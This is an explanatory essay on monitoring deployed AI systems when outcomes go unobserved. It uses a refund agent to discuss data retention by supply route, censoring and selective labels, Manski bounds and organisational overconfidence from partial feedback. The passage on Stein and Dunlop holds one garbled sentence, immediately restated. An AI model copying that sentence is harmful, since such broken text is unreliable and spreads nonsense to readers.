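# Post-deployment monitoring when AI developers cannot observe real-world outcomes

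## What a developer can and cannot see after release

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after people have begun to use it for real work. Organisations test systems before release, mostly in controlled settings, but those tests miss problems. Users make requests that no tester thought of, the same input can produce different outputs, and the system becomes part of larger software that its developer has never seen. Monitoring usually involves two kinds of organisation. The developer builds the model or agent and supplies it to others, and the deployer puts it to use. For example, a shop is a deployer when it uses an AI agent for customer service. An agent is a system that acts on its own, such as by looking up an order or issuing a payment, as well as answering questions.

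A developer can often record everything its system did without knowing what resulted. An action is something the system does, such as giving an answer, changing a file or refusing a payment. An outcome is what follows from that action in the world, often weeks later and in somebody else's records. Between the two comes an immediate response, such as the user's next message, a click on a thumbs-down button, or silence. Developers can easily mistake the response for the outcome because the log (the stored record of inputs, outputs, actions and the replies they got) contains the response but usually not the outcome.

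In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a definition of post-deployment monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). "Post-deployment" begins once a system is in at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" covers any type of measurement, continuous or not, from formal evaluation to plain data collection. The document draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from ten or more federal agencies. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from the hosts' notes, which two reviewers sorted by theme. The document is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often monitoring catches anything, and its literature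 review stops in June 2025.

Rao and colleagues limit their definition to the AI system and the components it immediately interacts with, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. One of their six categories is "large-scale impacts", but they define it as measuring properties of the system that have wide effects downstream. The other five cover whether the system still works, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it withstands attack and whether it follows the rules. This limit is a sensible way to keep a study finite, but people directly affected by the system can fall outside it, such as a customer whom an agent wrongly refuses.

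### One refused refund

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund requests. One customer wants her $60 back because her kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the order record and the returns policy, concludes that she has missed the deadline, and refuses. She doesn't reply, and the log entry is "request denied, conversation closed".

The entry accurately records the action and the customer's immediate response, which was silence. But it would look the same whether she accepted the decision or gave up in disgust, and it doesn't record what happened next. The retailer doesn't know that she is sixty dollars down. She may ask her bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback), in which case the bank and the retailer's finance department will both have a record, though perhaps under a payment reference that nobody has matched to the chat. Or she may shop somewhere else from now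 on, and the retailer will be unable to tell her apart from a customer who doesn't need another kettle.

Nobody knows whether the refusal was right, and nobody will unless somebody rereads the case, checks the delivery date and asks for a photograph of the kettle.

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offer a scheme that helps to sort this out. They divide what one might want to know after release into three kinds:

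- Integration: which applications incorporate a model, in which sectors and countries. The developer of the refund agent may know that the retailer is a customer.
- Use: what happens inside the application, including activity logs, user feedback and flagged misuse. This is where "request denied, conversation closed" belongs.
- Incidents and impacts: harms, near misses and wider social effects, with some account of why they occurred. The lost sixty dollars belongs here, and so does the lost custom.

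They also set out what each of four groups is in a position to know: the hosts that make models available (cloud companies or the developers themselves), the firms that build applications, the users, and the people the system affects, who may never have used it. For example, if an AI screening tool rejects a job applicant, she is an affected person even though she has no account with any of the companies involved.

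A further distinction in their notes seems to me-free reading to matter more than the scheme itself.

In their notes, Stein and Dunlop also distinguish information that already exists and that its holder need only disclose, such as the bank's file of chargebacks, from information that somebody must spend money to produce, such as a verdict on whether the refusal was fair. This distinction matters more for the refund case than the scheme itself. They judge that most companies have plenty of the first kind and lack the second.

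*Position*, a NeurIPS machine-learning conference paper by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, argues that the value of the three kinds of information comes from combining them, since only then can anyone causally link the use of AI to its effects. For the kettle, that means combining the transcript, the payment record and the bank's record of the dispute, though no party has all three by default.

### What comes back by each route of supply

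How much of the transcript the developer receives depends on how it supplied the system. The examples below show the same refusal under six common supply routes, with retention terms from OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026.

| Route of supply | What returns to the developer | What it could learn of the refused refund |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Prompts, replies, ratings and bug reports | If a clerk pasted the request into the app: the advice to refuse, but not whether the clerk took it |
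| API on ordinary terms | Prompts, replies and any results the deployer's software sends back; OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default | The refusal and the silence after it, until deletion |
| Cloud reseller | Varies with the service; the cloud company may hold the text instead | Possibly nothing about the individual case |
| API with zero data retention | Account and usage figures, safety signals, flagged content in some cases | That the retailer's account was active |
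| Customer-run or air-gapped copy | Whatever the customer chooses to send | Nothing by default |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing by default | Nothing, including the fact that the retailer uses the model |

The retailer's software sends text to the model and gets text back through an interface called an API. To refuse a refund, the model writes a command and the retailer's software carries it out. The software may report the result in its next message, so the developer receives the command and whatever the retailer passes on. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a 30-day limit for deleting API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and services that store files. Anthropic keeps chats in its business apps until the customer deletes them, and keeps feedback sent with the thumbs buttons for five years. If the chargeback arrives on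 day 45, the developer has probably deleted the API transcript that would explain it.

A developer that keeps transcripts may also not read them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. A system built to find misuse is unlikely to flag a polite refusal based on a misread delivery date.

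When cloud companies resell a model, who handles the customer's data can depend on which company sells it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock the cloud provider has that role, and Anthropic states that retained data stays in the provider's environment. Yet AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers who want certain models to instruct it, through a setting, to retain data and share it with the model's provider. The two statements are hard to reconcile without the contracts, though perhaps AWS shares data only in particular circumstances.

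### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing the request, with some exceptions. OpenAI still retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It offers zero data retention only to customers it has approved, and it makes them responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated filters for misuse, and may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.

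In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed the option. Its *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, though some eligible customers can get a temporary exemption. The list of these models had grown to six by November. The company's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request alone and then discards it can miss the pattern.

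Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept, and both companies have since looked for a way to spot patterns without holding the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated software examines related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity, but not the prompts behind it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the monitoring data sits in the customer's cloud account and the flags go to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

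These systems look for threats such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, and do not check for problems such as a cracked kettle. They do, however, affect who could find out about such problems. A retailer that stores the transcripts itself also holds the order records and chargeback notices, and could match them. Only the developer can fix the model, but it has to wait for the retailer to report the problem.

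### Copies beyond the developer's reach

When a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) can be downloaded, anyone can run the model, and the developer has no built-in way to learn about outcomes. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Rao and colleagues also record, without an answer, another participant's question about how anyone could monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, one with no connection to outside networks.

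A developer may be unable to see how its models are used on classified networks. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to a federal appeals court. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's argument that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, Anthropic has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". Anthropic was answering the charge that it might interfere with military operations, so it had good reason to stress how little it could do.

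A developer may be able to monitor its model even when the work is secret. OpenAI describes its own agreement with the department as cloud-only, with safety systems that OpenAI runs and security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". This is also a company's account of its own contract, and it leaves unclear how much those staff can read. If they can read everything, they can see what an officer asked and what the model replied, but they would still need the department's records to learn whether the officer acted on the reply and what happened next.

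## Why an outcome goes unobserved

A developer or deployer may fail to learn an outcome for at least five reasons: another party holds the record of it, it comes late, the system's own action hides it, nobody can trace it to the system, or the question is about something that never happened. People tend to group all five as missing data, but a remedy for one often does nothing for the rest. For example, access to every other organisation's records would still leave many outcomes unobserved.

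The refund agent runs into all of them. Suppose it paid 6,000 of its 10,000 requests and refused 4,000.

### Five reasons and their remedies

In the simplest case, someone else has already recorded the outcome, such as a bank that has a record of a disputed charge. The developer can learn of it without an experiment, but needs permission and a reference number that matches the payment to the chat. Permission can be hard to get. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also restrict sharing. Some cases never enter the retailer's records, such as when a clerk pastes a request into a chatbot on a personal account.

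Other outcomes have not happened yet. If the retailer counts disputes a week after launch, it will find few, because customers take time to complain and banks take time to rule. The retailer can wait, keep the chat records long enough to match them to disputes, and compare requests of the same age. Otherwise, a surge in requests before Christmas, for example, will lower the dispute rate even if the agent's decisions have not improved, because the newest requests have not had time to produce disputes. Even if the retailer waits, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the disputes it caused arrive.

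An outcome is censored when the system's own action prevents anyone from seeing it. If the agent pays a refund, the customer returns the kettle and the warehouse can inspect it. If the agent refuses, she keeps the kettle and nobody examines the claim. Waiting doesn't reveal the outcome, and the bank's file doesn't help if she never calls the bank. To learn the outcome, the retailer has to handle at least some cases differently. It could re-examine a sample of refusals, or pay a few requests that the agent decided to refuse. The latter are held-back cases, in which the system decides but nobody carries out its decision.

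Attribution fails when the retailer can see an effect but cannot trace it to the agent. Suppose repeat purchases fall by 1% in the month after launch, but in that month the retailer also raised its delivery charge and a rival held a sale. Even in a single case, if one company's model reads the customer's photograph and another's writes the decision, it may be unclear which model caused a plainly wrong refusal. It helps to keep better records, such as which model version took each action, and to change one thing at a time. Identifiers for individual agents would help too, though Rao and colleagues describe them as neither standardised nor mature.

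Even with complete and correctly matched records, the retailer could not observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the agent. Suppose 300 of the refused customers never shop there again. The agent is an improvement if human clerks would have driven away 500 customers, but it has done damage if they would have driven away only 100. Because clerks did not handle these requests, the retailer can only estimate how many customers they would have driven away, using similar requests that clerks did handle.

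Several of these reasons can apply to a single case. If the customer with the cracked kettle disputes the charge with her bank, the dispute arrives on day 45, stays in the bank's files and has a payment reference that doesn't show an AI agent was involved. The developer could recover it with a data-sharing agreement, a longer wait and a better reference number. If she gives up instead, none of these would help, because nobody has examined her claim.

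### What practitioners ran into

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, with two of the groups coming from different teams at the same bank. Participants described actual incidents, including how a fault surfaced, how the team investigated it and what had caused it. The paper is more about predictive models, which turn data into scores, than about conversational agents, but the teams described much the same obstacles as the refund agent's owner would face.

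Teams in four of the seven sessions tracked outcomes such as conversion rates, customer satisfaction or losses prevented. Teams in six sessions tracked summary figures for the model's predictions, which are much easier to collect.

Participants in three sessions described censoring, in which the use of a model's output prevents some outcomes from being observed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation system, where no one can observe how users would have responded to content they weren't shown. Similarly, if a hospital intervenes early with a patient a model flagged as at risk, it may prevent the readmission that would have confirmed the prediction. One team dealt with censoring by asking the affected customers whether the intervention had been appropriate. Others deliberately did not act on the predictions for a small share of cases, which one practitioner called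 "control traffic".

In two sessions, participants complained that feedback arrived too late for them to check a model within a reasonable time. An e-commerce team complained about attribution, because each change to its model had a small effect while the rest of the software and the market also kept changing. The business figures were "only observed all the way at the end", and by then the team could not tell how much of any change in them was due to the model.

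Organisational barriers, which participants described in four sessions, were the main reason teams did not collect outcomes. Two teams understood the censoring problem and knew about holding cases back, but regulation and business risk ruled it out. One of the two, at a large bank, also had no place in its product to ask customers for feedback, so it could use neither of the remedies the other teams had found. Other teams found experiments expensive and the effects small, so they spent their time building models instead.

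Many teams that could not observe outcomes relied on someone noticing problems. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. This can be slow. The same participant thought the team had taken a few months to notice that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

The researchers relied on participants' accounts of their work and did not inspect dashboards, alerts or incident tickets. Only two of the 37 participants were business stakeholders, who might have known more about where the outcomes end up. Seven sessions are also far too few to establish how common these problems are, but they show that real teams meet them separately and that a team can know the remedy without being allowed to use it.

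### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave the censoring problem its usual name. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case. The paper's leading example is bail. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he comes back. If she jails him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back. Her decisions therefore determine which cases get a label, and the labelled cases are not a random sample, because she released the people she expected to return.

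Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes notation. For example, an agent handling a refund request can pay it (action 1) or refuse it (action 0). Y(1) is what would follow if the agent paid, and Y(0) is what would follow if it refused. Both are defined before the agent decides. If D is the action it then takes, only Y(D) occurs, and the other outcome remains hypothetical.

For example, let Y(1) be 1 if opening the returned parcel would show that the claim is false, and 0 if it would show that the claim is true. The retailer can see Y(1) only where D = 1. The customer's kettle is cracked, so Y(1) = 0. But the agent refused her claim, so D = 0 and the retailer never records the value of Y(1).

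The same notation covers the counterfactual question. Let Y now be 1 if the customer shops there again within a year. The effect of paying her rather than refusing her is Y(1) − Y(0), and one of the two terms is missing for every request, including those the agent paid. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect over many customers, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average. To compare the agent with human clerks, they would use the same formula with "the agent decides" and "a clerk decides" as the two actions.

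Judges also act on things that nobody writes down, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Two defendants with identical files may therefore differ in ways that affected both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a complication in addition to the missing labels. An AI agent should be easier to study in this respect, because a full log contains all the text on which it based its decision.

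The standard correction for a skewed sample is to give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. To learn about refused requests, the retailer would look at similar requests that the agent paid. But if the agent refuses every request made after the 30-day deadline, there are no paid requests from day 31 to look at. Statisticians call this problem a lack of overlap, and it probably gets worse with an agent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records contain every relevant fact.

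Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method, called contraction, that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Some judges, for example, release many more defendants than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, the most lenient judge's caseload resembles everyone else's, but the outcomes are known for far more of her defendants. An algorithm ranks the defendants she released by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest until the share released matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers can then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's, using only observed outcomes.

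A retailer with thirty clerks could do something similar, since some clerks pay out more readily than others. Replacing them with one agent that applies the same policy to everybody removes the variation the method depends on. Some variation may remain, because a language model can give different answers to the same request, but probably only for borderline requests. The clerks' old records are still useful, though they are also selective. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core of the problem as having to judge a new system with data from the decision system it is supposed to improve on.

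### How much the missing outcomes could matter

The retailer can calculate exactly how much the unseen cases could change the number of failures. Call a decision a failure if the agent paid a false claim or refused a good one. Suppose the agent paid 6,000 requests and refused 4,000, and the warehouse opened 2,000 of the parcels returned from the paid requests and found 40 in which the agent should not have paid. The retailer doesn't know whether the agent decided correctly on the other 4,000 payments or any of the 4,000 refusals, so the number of failures among the 10,000 decisions could be anywhere from 40 to 8,040.

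The figure of 2%, or 40 out of 2,000, includes only wrong payments. The warehouse can't find a wrong refusal, because a refused customer doesn't send anything back.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains a more careful method, which he first proposed in 1989. Let F = 1 if a decision failed, and let Z = 1 if the retailer knows the outcome and 0 if it does not. P stands for the share of cases, and the vertical bar means "among the cases where". The overall failure rate is then a weighted average of two groups:

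P(F = 1) = P(F = 1 | Z = 1) × P(Z = 1) + P(F = 1 | Z = 0) × P(Z = 0)

The retailer's records supply three of the four numbers on the right. The failure rate among known cases is 2%, known cases make up 20% of the total, and unknown cases make up 80%. Nothing in the records gives the failure rate among the unknown cases, so call it q:

P(F = 1) = 0.02 × 0.2 + q × 0.8 = 0.004 + 0.8q

Since q is a share, it is between 0 and 1. The overall failure rate is therefore between 0.4%, if every unseen decision was right (q = 0), and 80.4%, if every one was wrong (q = 1). This range is 80 percentage points wide, which is the share of outcomes that the retailer doesn't know. The number of failures is between 40 and 8,040.

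These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds. Manski's general term for the situation is partial identification, which means that the evidence rules out some answers but leaves more than one. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no other calculation from the same records can narrow them without a further assumption. The rule works for scales as well as yes-or-no outcomes. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width of the bounds for a scale from 1 to M as (M − 1) times the share missing. If a fifth of customers rate the agent from 1 to 5 and their average is 4.5, the average among all customers could be anything from 1.7 to 4.9.

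Many organisations in effect report the lower end. If a retailer counts every case without a known problem as a success, it has set q to zero and will report a failure rate of 0.4%. Chang and Wiens (2024) study the medical version of this mistake, in which researchers record patients who never had a diagnostic test as free of the disease. The error can affect some groups more than others, because doctors test some groups less often, and a model trained on such records may make the disparity worse. The same could happen with refunds. If customers who write confident English get their cases reopened more often, the retailer will more often count wrong refusals of other customers as successes.

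### Assumptions that narrow the range

A range from 0.4% to 80.4% is not much use to a manager, so people add assumptions. They usually assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether the retailer knows an outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is. The unseen decisions would then fail as often as the seen ones, so q would be 2% and the range would narrow to a single figure. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for observational data, unlike data from a well-run randomised experiment. It is a poor assumption here because every refusal is among the unseen cases.

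Weaker assumptions lie in between. Suppose the warehouse opened every third parcel off the lorry, regardless of the customer or the goods. The 2,000 opened parcels are then a fair sample of all 6,000 payments, and about 120 of the 6,000 would have been wrong. The number of wrong decisions among the 4,000 refusals is still unknown. Now suppose the retailer also assumes that the agent got at most one refusal in ten wrong. The results below ignore sampling error.

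| What the retailer assumes | Failure rate | What could check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% to 80.4% | No check needed |
| The warehouse picked parcels without regard to their merits | 1.2% to 41.2% | Asking how the warehouse picked them |
| The same, and at most one refusal in ten was wrong | 1.2% to 5.2% | Re-examining some refusals |
| Unseen decisions fail as often as seen ones | 2% | Re-examining some of all the unseen cases |

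*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies an idea like the one in the second row to a study of HIV in Malawi. If some people's results are missing for reasons unrelated to infection, researchers can treat those people as a random sample and make worst-case assumptions only about the others with missing results. The assumption in the third row limits how different the unseen cases can be from the observed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a general framework for such limits.

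None of the checks in the last column uses the records the retailer already has. To see why, suppose two retailers have identical records, but all 8,000 unseen decisions were right at one and wrong at the other. Any statistical test on these records would give both retailers the same result, so neither could use it to find out whether its unseen decisions were right. They would need new information, such as how the warehouse picks its parcels or what is wrong with some of the kettles.

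Combining groups can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians for whom the worst-case bounds on patients' survival are 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If their patients are equally likely to survive, the true rate must lie within all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. Records can sometimes disprove this assumption. If two of the ranges did not overlap, the patients could not all have the same chance of survival. But the assumption can still be false when all the ranges overlap.

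Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Strong assumptions can still be correct. The retailer may have excellent reasons to believe that its agent gets fewer than one refusal in ten wrong, perhaps because it spent years checking clerks who followed the same policy. It should then state those reasons along with the figure of 1.2% to 5.2%, because most of the precision comes from them.

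According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide. Width is a particular problem for the counterfactual question of how clerks would have handled the same requests. If the agent handled all 10,000 requests, the share of customers that clerks would have driven away could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the bounds alone can never show whether the agent did better. Worst-case bounds also don't work for outcomes without a natural limit, such as the money lost through a single bad decision.

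The width of the bounds is still useful. A retailer that reports a 2% failure rate has observed 40 failures in 2,000 decisions and has only an assumption about the other 8,000. If its managers would withdraw the agent at a failure rate of 5%, they can see from the bounds that the records can't settle whether to do so. Refusals account for 40 of the 80 points between the bounds, so they are the first place to look.

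### Whether more data would help

The retailer could respond by collecting more cases. AI systems handle enormous numbers of requests, and a million cases might settle the question if ten thousand were too few.

More cases do reduce one kind of error. If the retailer treats its 2,000 opened parcels as a random sample of a much longer stream, their 2% failure rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If the agent instead handles a million requests and the warehouse opens 200,000 parcels and finds 4,000 failures, the margin shrinks to about 0.06 points. But the retailer now has 800,000 decisions with unknown outcomes instead of 8,000. The overall failure rate is still 0.004 + 0.8q, so it could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 80.4%. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which vanishes as a sample grows, from identification problems,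 which remain however large it gets. A dashboard showing 2.00%, plus or minus 0.06, looks far more trustworthy than one showing 2.0%, plus or minus 0.6, although both depend on the same guess about q.

More data of the same kind can make a model's predictions worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with a small artificial example, which can be restated in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one group, which makes up a tenth of applicants, and rejects the rest. The lender then retrains the model on the applicants it accepted, all of whom repaid. Training on all applicants would push the model towards accepting everyone, but training only on the accepted group pushes it as far as possible the other way, until it predicts with near certainty that the rejected nine-tenths would default.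 Further repaid loans will not correct the model, since they all come from the accepted tenth.

The paper's remedy is close to the calculation above. For each rejected applicant, the lender assumes a range of possible repayment rates and trains against the worst case. The paper proves that the result of one round of this retraining stays within a limited distance of what full information would have produced. This limit gets tighter as the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the range for those it rejects.

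Some kinds of additional data do help. More time brings in the late outcomes. More detail about each request can make it easier to believe that seen and unseen cases are alike, though it can't prove it. Another 990,000 requests handled in the usual way would leave the range 80 points wide, but learning the outcomes of more of the existing cases narrows it directly. If the retailer knew 9,000 of its 10,000 outcomes, the range would be only 10 points wide. It may need far fewer than 9,000. If the warehouse did pick its parcels fairly, and somebody chose 400 of the 4,000 refusals at random and established the truth about each, the retailer would know its overall failure rate to within about two or three percentage points.

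## How organisations learn, and mislearn, from partial feedback

A retailer choosing between two refund agents would probably prefer the one whose developer has more customers. A developer with millions of decisions behind it, one might think, must know far more about its errors than a newcomer does. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Experience yields feedback. When the system acts, the developer learns how the action turned out.
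2. The feedback is representative. The cases the developer hears about are like the ones it doesn't.
3. The organisation draws the right lesson from the feedback and acts on it.

More experience improves a developer's knowledge if all three are true, but if any one is false, the developer can become more confident without learning much about its errors.

### Does experience yield feedback?

The best evidence that it does comes from factories. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organisations change their routines, describe studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War. The more airframes a manufacturer had built, the less labour the next one took. If C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe and a is a constant, the cost of the nth is roughly:

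Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ

If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labour cost by about a fifth, and the hundredth airframe takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first. The same curve fits production costs reasonably well for many products, firms and countries, although the rate of learning varies a lot.

A manufacturer can measure the labour cost of every airframe as soon as it is finished. The refund agent's developer can likewise measure the computing cost and response time of each request, and will probably reduce both. But after 10,000 requests, or even ten million, the developer could still not know whether the agent's decisions were right.

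Organisations also fail to record outcomes they could have recorded. Levitt and March point out that recording costs money, and that organisations treat some outcomes as irrelevant to future decisions, sometimes without deciding to. One of their examples is a company that forecasts the return on an investment but never compares the forecast with what it earned. Such a company could make many investments without learning whether its forecasts were accurate.

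### Is the feedback representative?

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are so confident in poor judgement. Researchers had found that clinicians' predictions were often inaccurate and sometimes had no validity, but experience didn't seem to make people doubt such judgements. Part of the explanation is censoring, which *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) illustrates with rejected job applicants. Employers don't see how these applicants would have performed. If most applicants would have done well, an employer who hires at random will mostly see good employees and may conclude that it is good at choosing them.

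The same can happen with refunds. Suppose two retailers each receive 10,000 requests, pay 6,000 of them and later learn whether each paid request was genuine. Retailer A's agent in effect chooses which requests to pay at random, but 98% of the requests it receives are genuine. Retailer B's agent is skilled, but only 70% of the requests it receives are genuine.

| | Retailer A (lottery) | Retailer B (skilled agent) |
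|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests among the 10,000 | 9,800 | 7,000 |
| Payments that were right | 5,880 of 6,000 (98%) | 5,700 of 6,000 (95%) |
| Refusals that were right | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 2,700 of 4,000 (67.5%) |
| All decisions that were right | 59.6% | 84% |

Each retailer sees only the payments. If they compare results, they will conclude that A's agent is better, even though it refused 3,920 people with genuine claims. A lottery could also have produced the warehouse's 98% success rate in the earlier example, if 98% of requests were genuine.

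The base rate, which is the share of cases that are genuine, can make poor judgement look good, and so can the selection ratio, which is the share of cases that the decision-maker accepts. If A's agent paid only the 1,000 clearest claims, nearly all its payments would be right, but it would have refused about 8,800 genuine requests. Acting on a case can also change how it turns out. A customer who gets a quick refund may buy more afterwards, and if the retailer takes her purchases as a sign that the agent can recognise good customers, it credits the agent with the effect of the money. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined such factors with the true quality of the judgement, and found that people could learn overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

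Seeing more cases doesn't correct this and may make it worse, because 5,880 correct payments sound more impressive than 59. Einhorn and Hogarth describe experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered outcomes as counts, not rates. To turn a count into a rate, people also have to pay attention to the times the event did not happen.

Partial feedback does not always mislead people. *Constructivist Coding*, an experimental paper in *Psychological Science*, found that selective feedback did not impair people's performance. Participants reconstructed their experience using general knowledge of the task, rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw. But the experiment used a simple task, and a retailer that fills in missing outcomes from general knowledge is making an assumption it can't check against its records.

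People can also judge from a skewed sample even when they have complete records. Investors can look up the value of everything they own, but Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, suggest that they judge their ability by the gains and losses they have realised by selling. In data from a Dutch bank and in experiments, investors who more often sold at a gain were overconfident about their ability, and in the experiments this led them to take more risk. A developer would make a similar mistake if it judged its agent by closed cases while disputed ones stayed open for months.

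### Does the organisation draw the right lesson?

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have wrongly connected actions to outcomes. Argyris and Schon give the example of managers who introduce a new policy, see profits rise and credit the policy, when the rise came from better market conditions.

Success makes this more likely. When times are good, only an exceptionally bad routine will fail, so an organisation becomes attached to whatever it happened to do first. For example, a retailer might launch its agent just as the Christmas returns are tailing off. Complaints fall, the team credits the wording of the agent's instructions, and nobody dares to change them for years. Every routine seems to fail when times are bad, so the organisation keeps switching without finding one that works. Targets can have a similar effect.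 If the retailer sets each month's target at roughly the previous month's score, whether it meets the target depends almost entirely on chance.

An organisation also gets better at whatever it uses most. A team that has spent a year adjusting an inferior agent may get better results from it than from a superior agent it tried for a week, and so never give the superior one a proper trial. Levitt and March call this a competency trap.

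Part of their remedy is to wait longer between changes. Organisations that make frequent small changes alter the situation before they have understood it, and are likely to drift at random instead of improving. This is awkward for an AI developer, which may replace a model before the disputes it caused arrive. Changing the model less often would make the results easier to interpret, but the developer would learn less about alternatives, and known faults would stay in place for longer.

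*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* examined US bank mergers, which are rare and complicated decisions, and found that mergers performed worse when managers believed their previous acquisitions had been more successful. This correlation may arise because managers who felt successful also took on harder mergers, but one would expect the opposite result if managers had accurately learned from experience how good they were.

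New information may not help someone who starts out overconfident. Suppose a retailer is sure its agent works well, and disputes go up. The retailer may decide that its customers have become less honest and tell the agent to refuse more requests. The extra refusals cause more disputes, which seem to confirm that the customers are dishonest. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested a theory of this kind in the laboratory. Overconfident participants repeatedly chose badly, misread the results and formed false beliefs about the quantity they were trying to learn. Experimenting and gathering more information didn't help them, and in some cases made their beliefs worse.

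### Learning from very few events

Some failures are so rare that a developer may have seen only one, or none. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that if the aviation industry learns mainly from accidents, it has less to learn from as it gets better at preventing them.

Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next case will be of a kind that hasn't appeared in the sample. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can reliably estimate this probability to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how rare events are distributed. So a developer whose agent has never paid a refund to the wrong person can't work out from that fact alone whether the risk is one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million.

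In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) looked at how organisations interpret their history when they have only a handful of rare events to learn from. One approach is to study a single event in much greater detail, treating it as a story with many parts instead of one data point. Another is to consider events that nearly happened or could have happened.

Suppose somebody closely rereads the refusal in the cracked kettle case and finds that the agent counted the 30-day limit from the order date, when under the policy it runs from the delivery date. The retailer can now search for every other refusal with the same mistake. It has learned from one case about a cause that may have affected hundreds of customers, although it still doesn't know how many other causes there are.

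March and colleagues do not claim that these methods guarantee valid knowledge. Levitt and March add that imagined histories introduce their own errors, and that serious events tend to set off disputes about responsibility and liability, which make it harder to agree on what happened.

### Near misses that look like successes

According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), organisations in nuclear power and aviation investigate their accidents in great detail but have few to investigate, so they also look for warning signs in near misses.

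People tend to see a near miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Those who knew about it felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

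Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a customer $6,000 instead of $60, but the payment system rejects the request because it exceeds a daily limit. The agent then refunds the right amount, the customer is satisfied, and a dashboard of completed refunds counts the case as a success. If the limit had been higher, the retailer would have lost $5,940.

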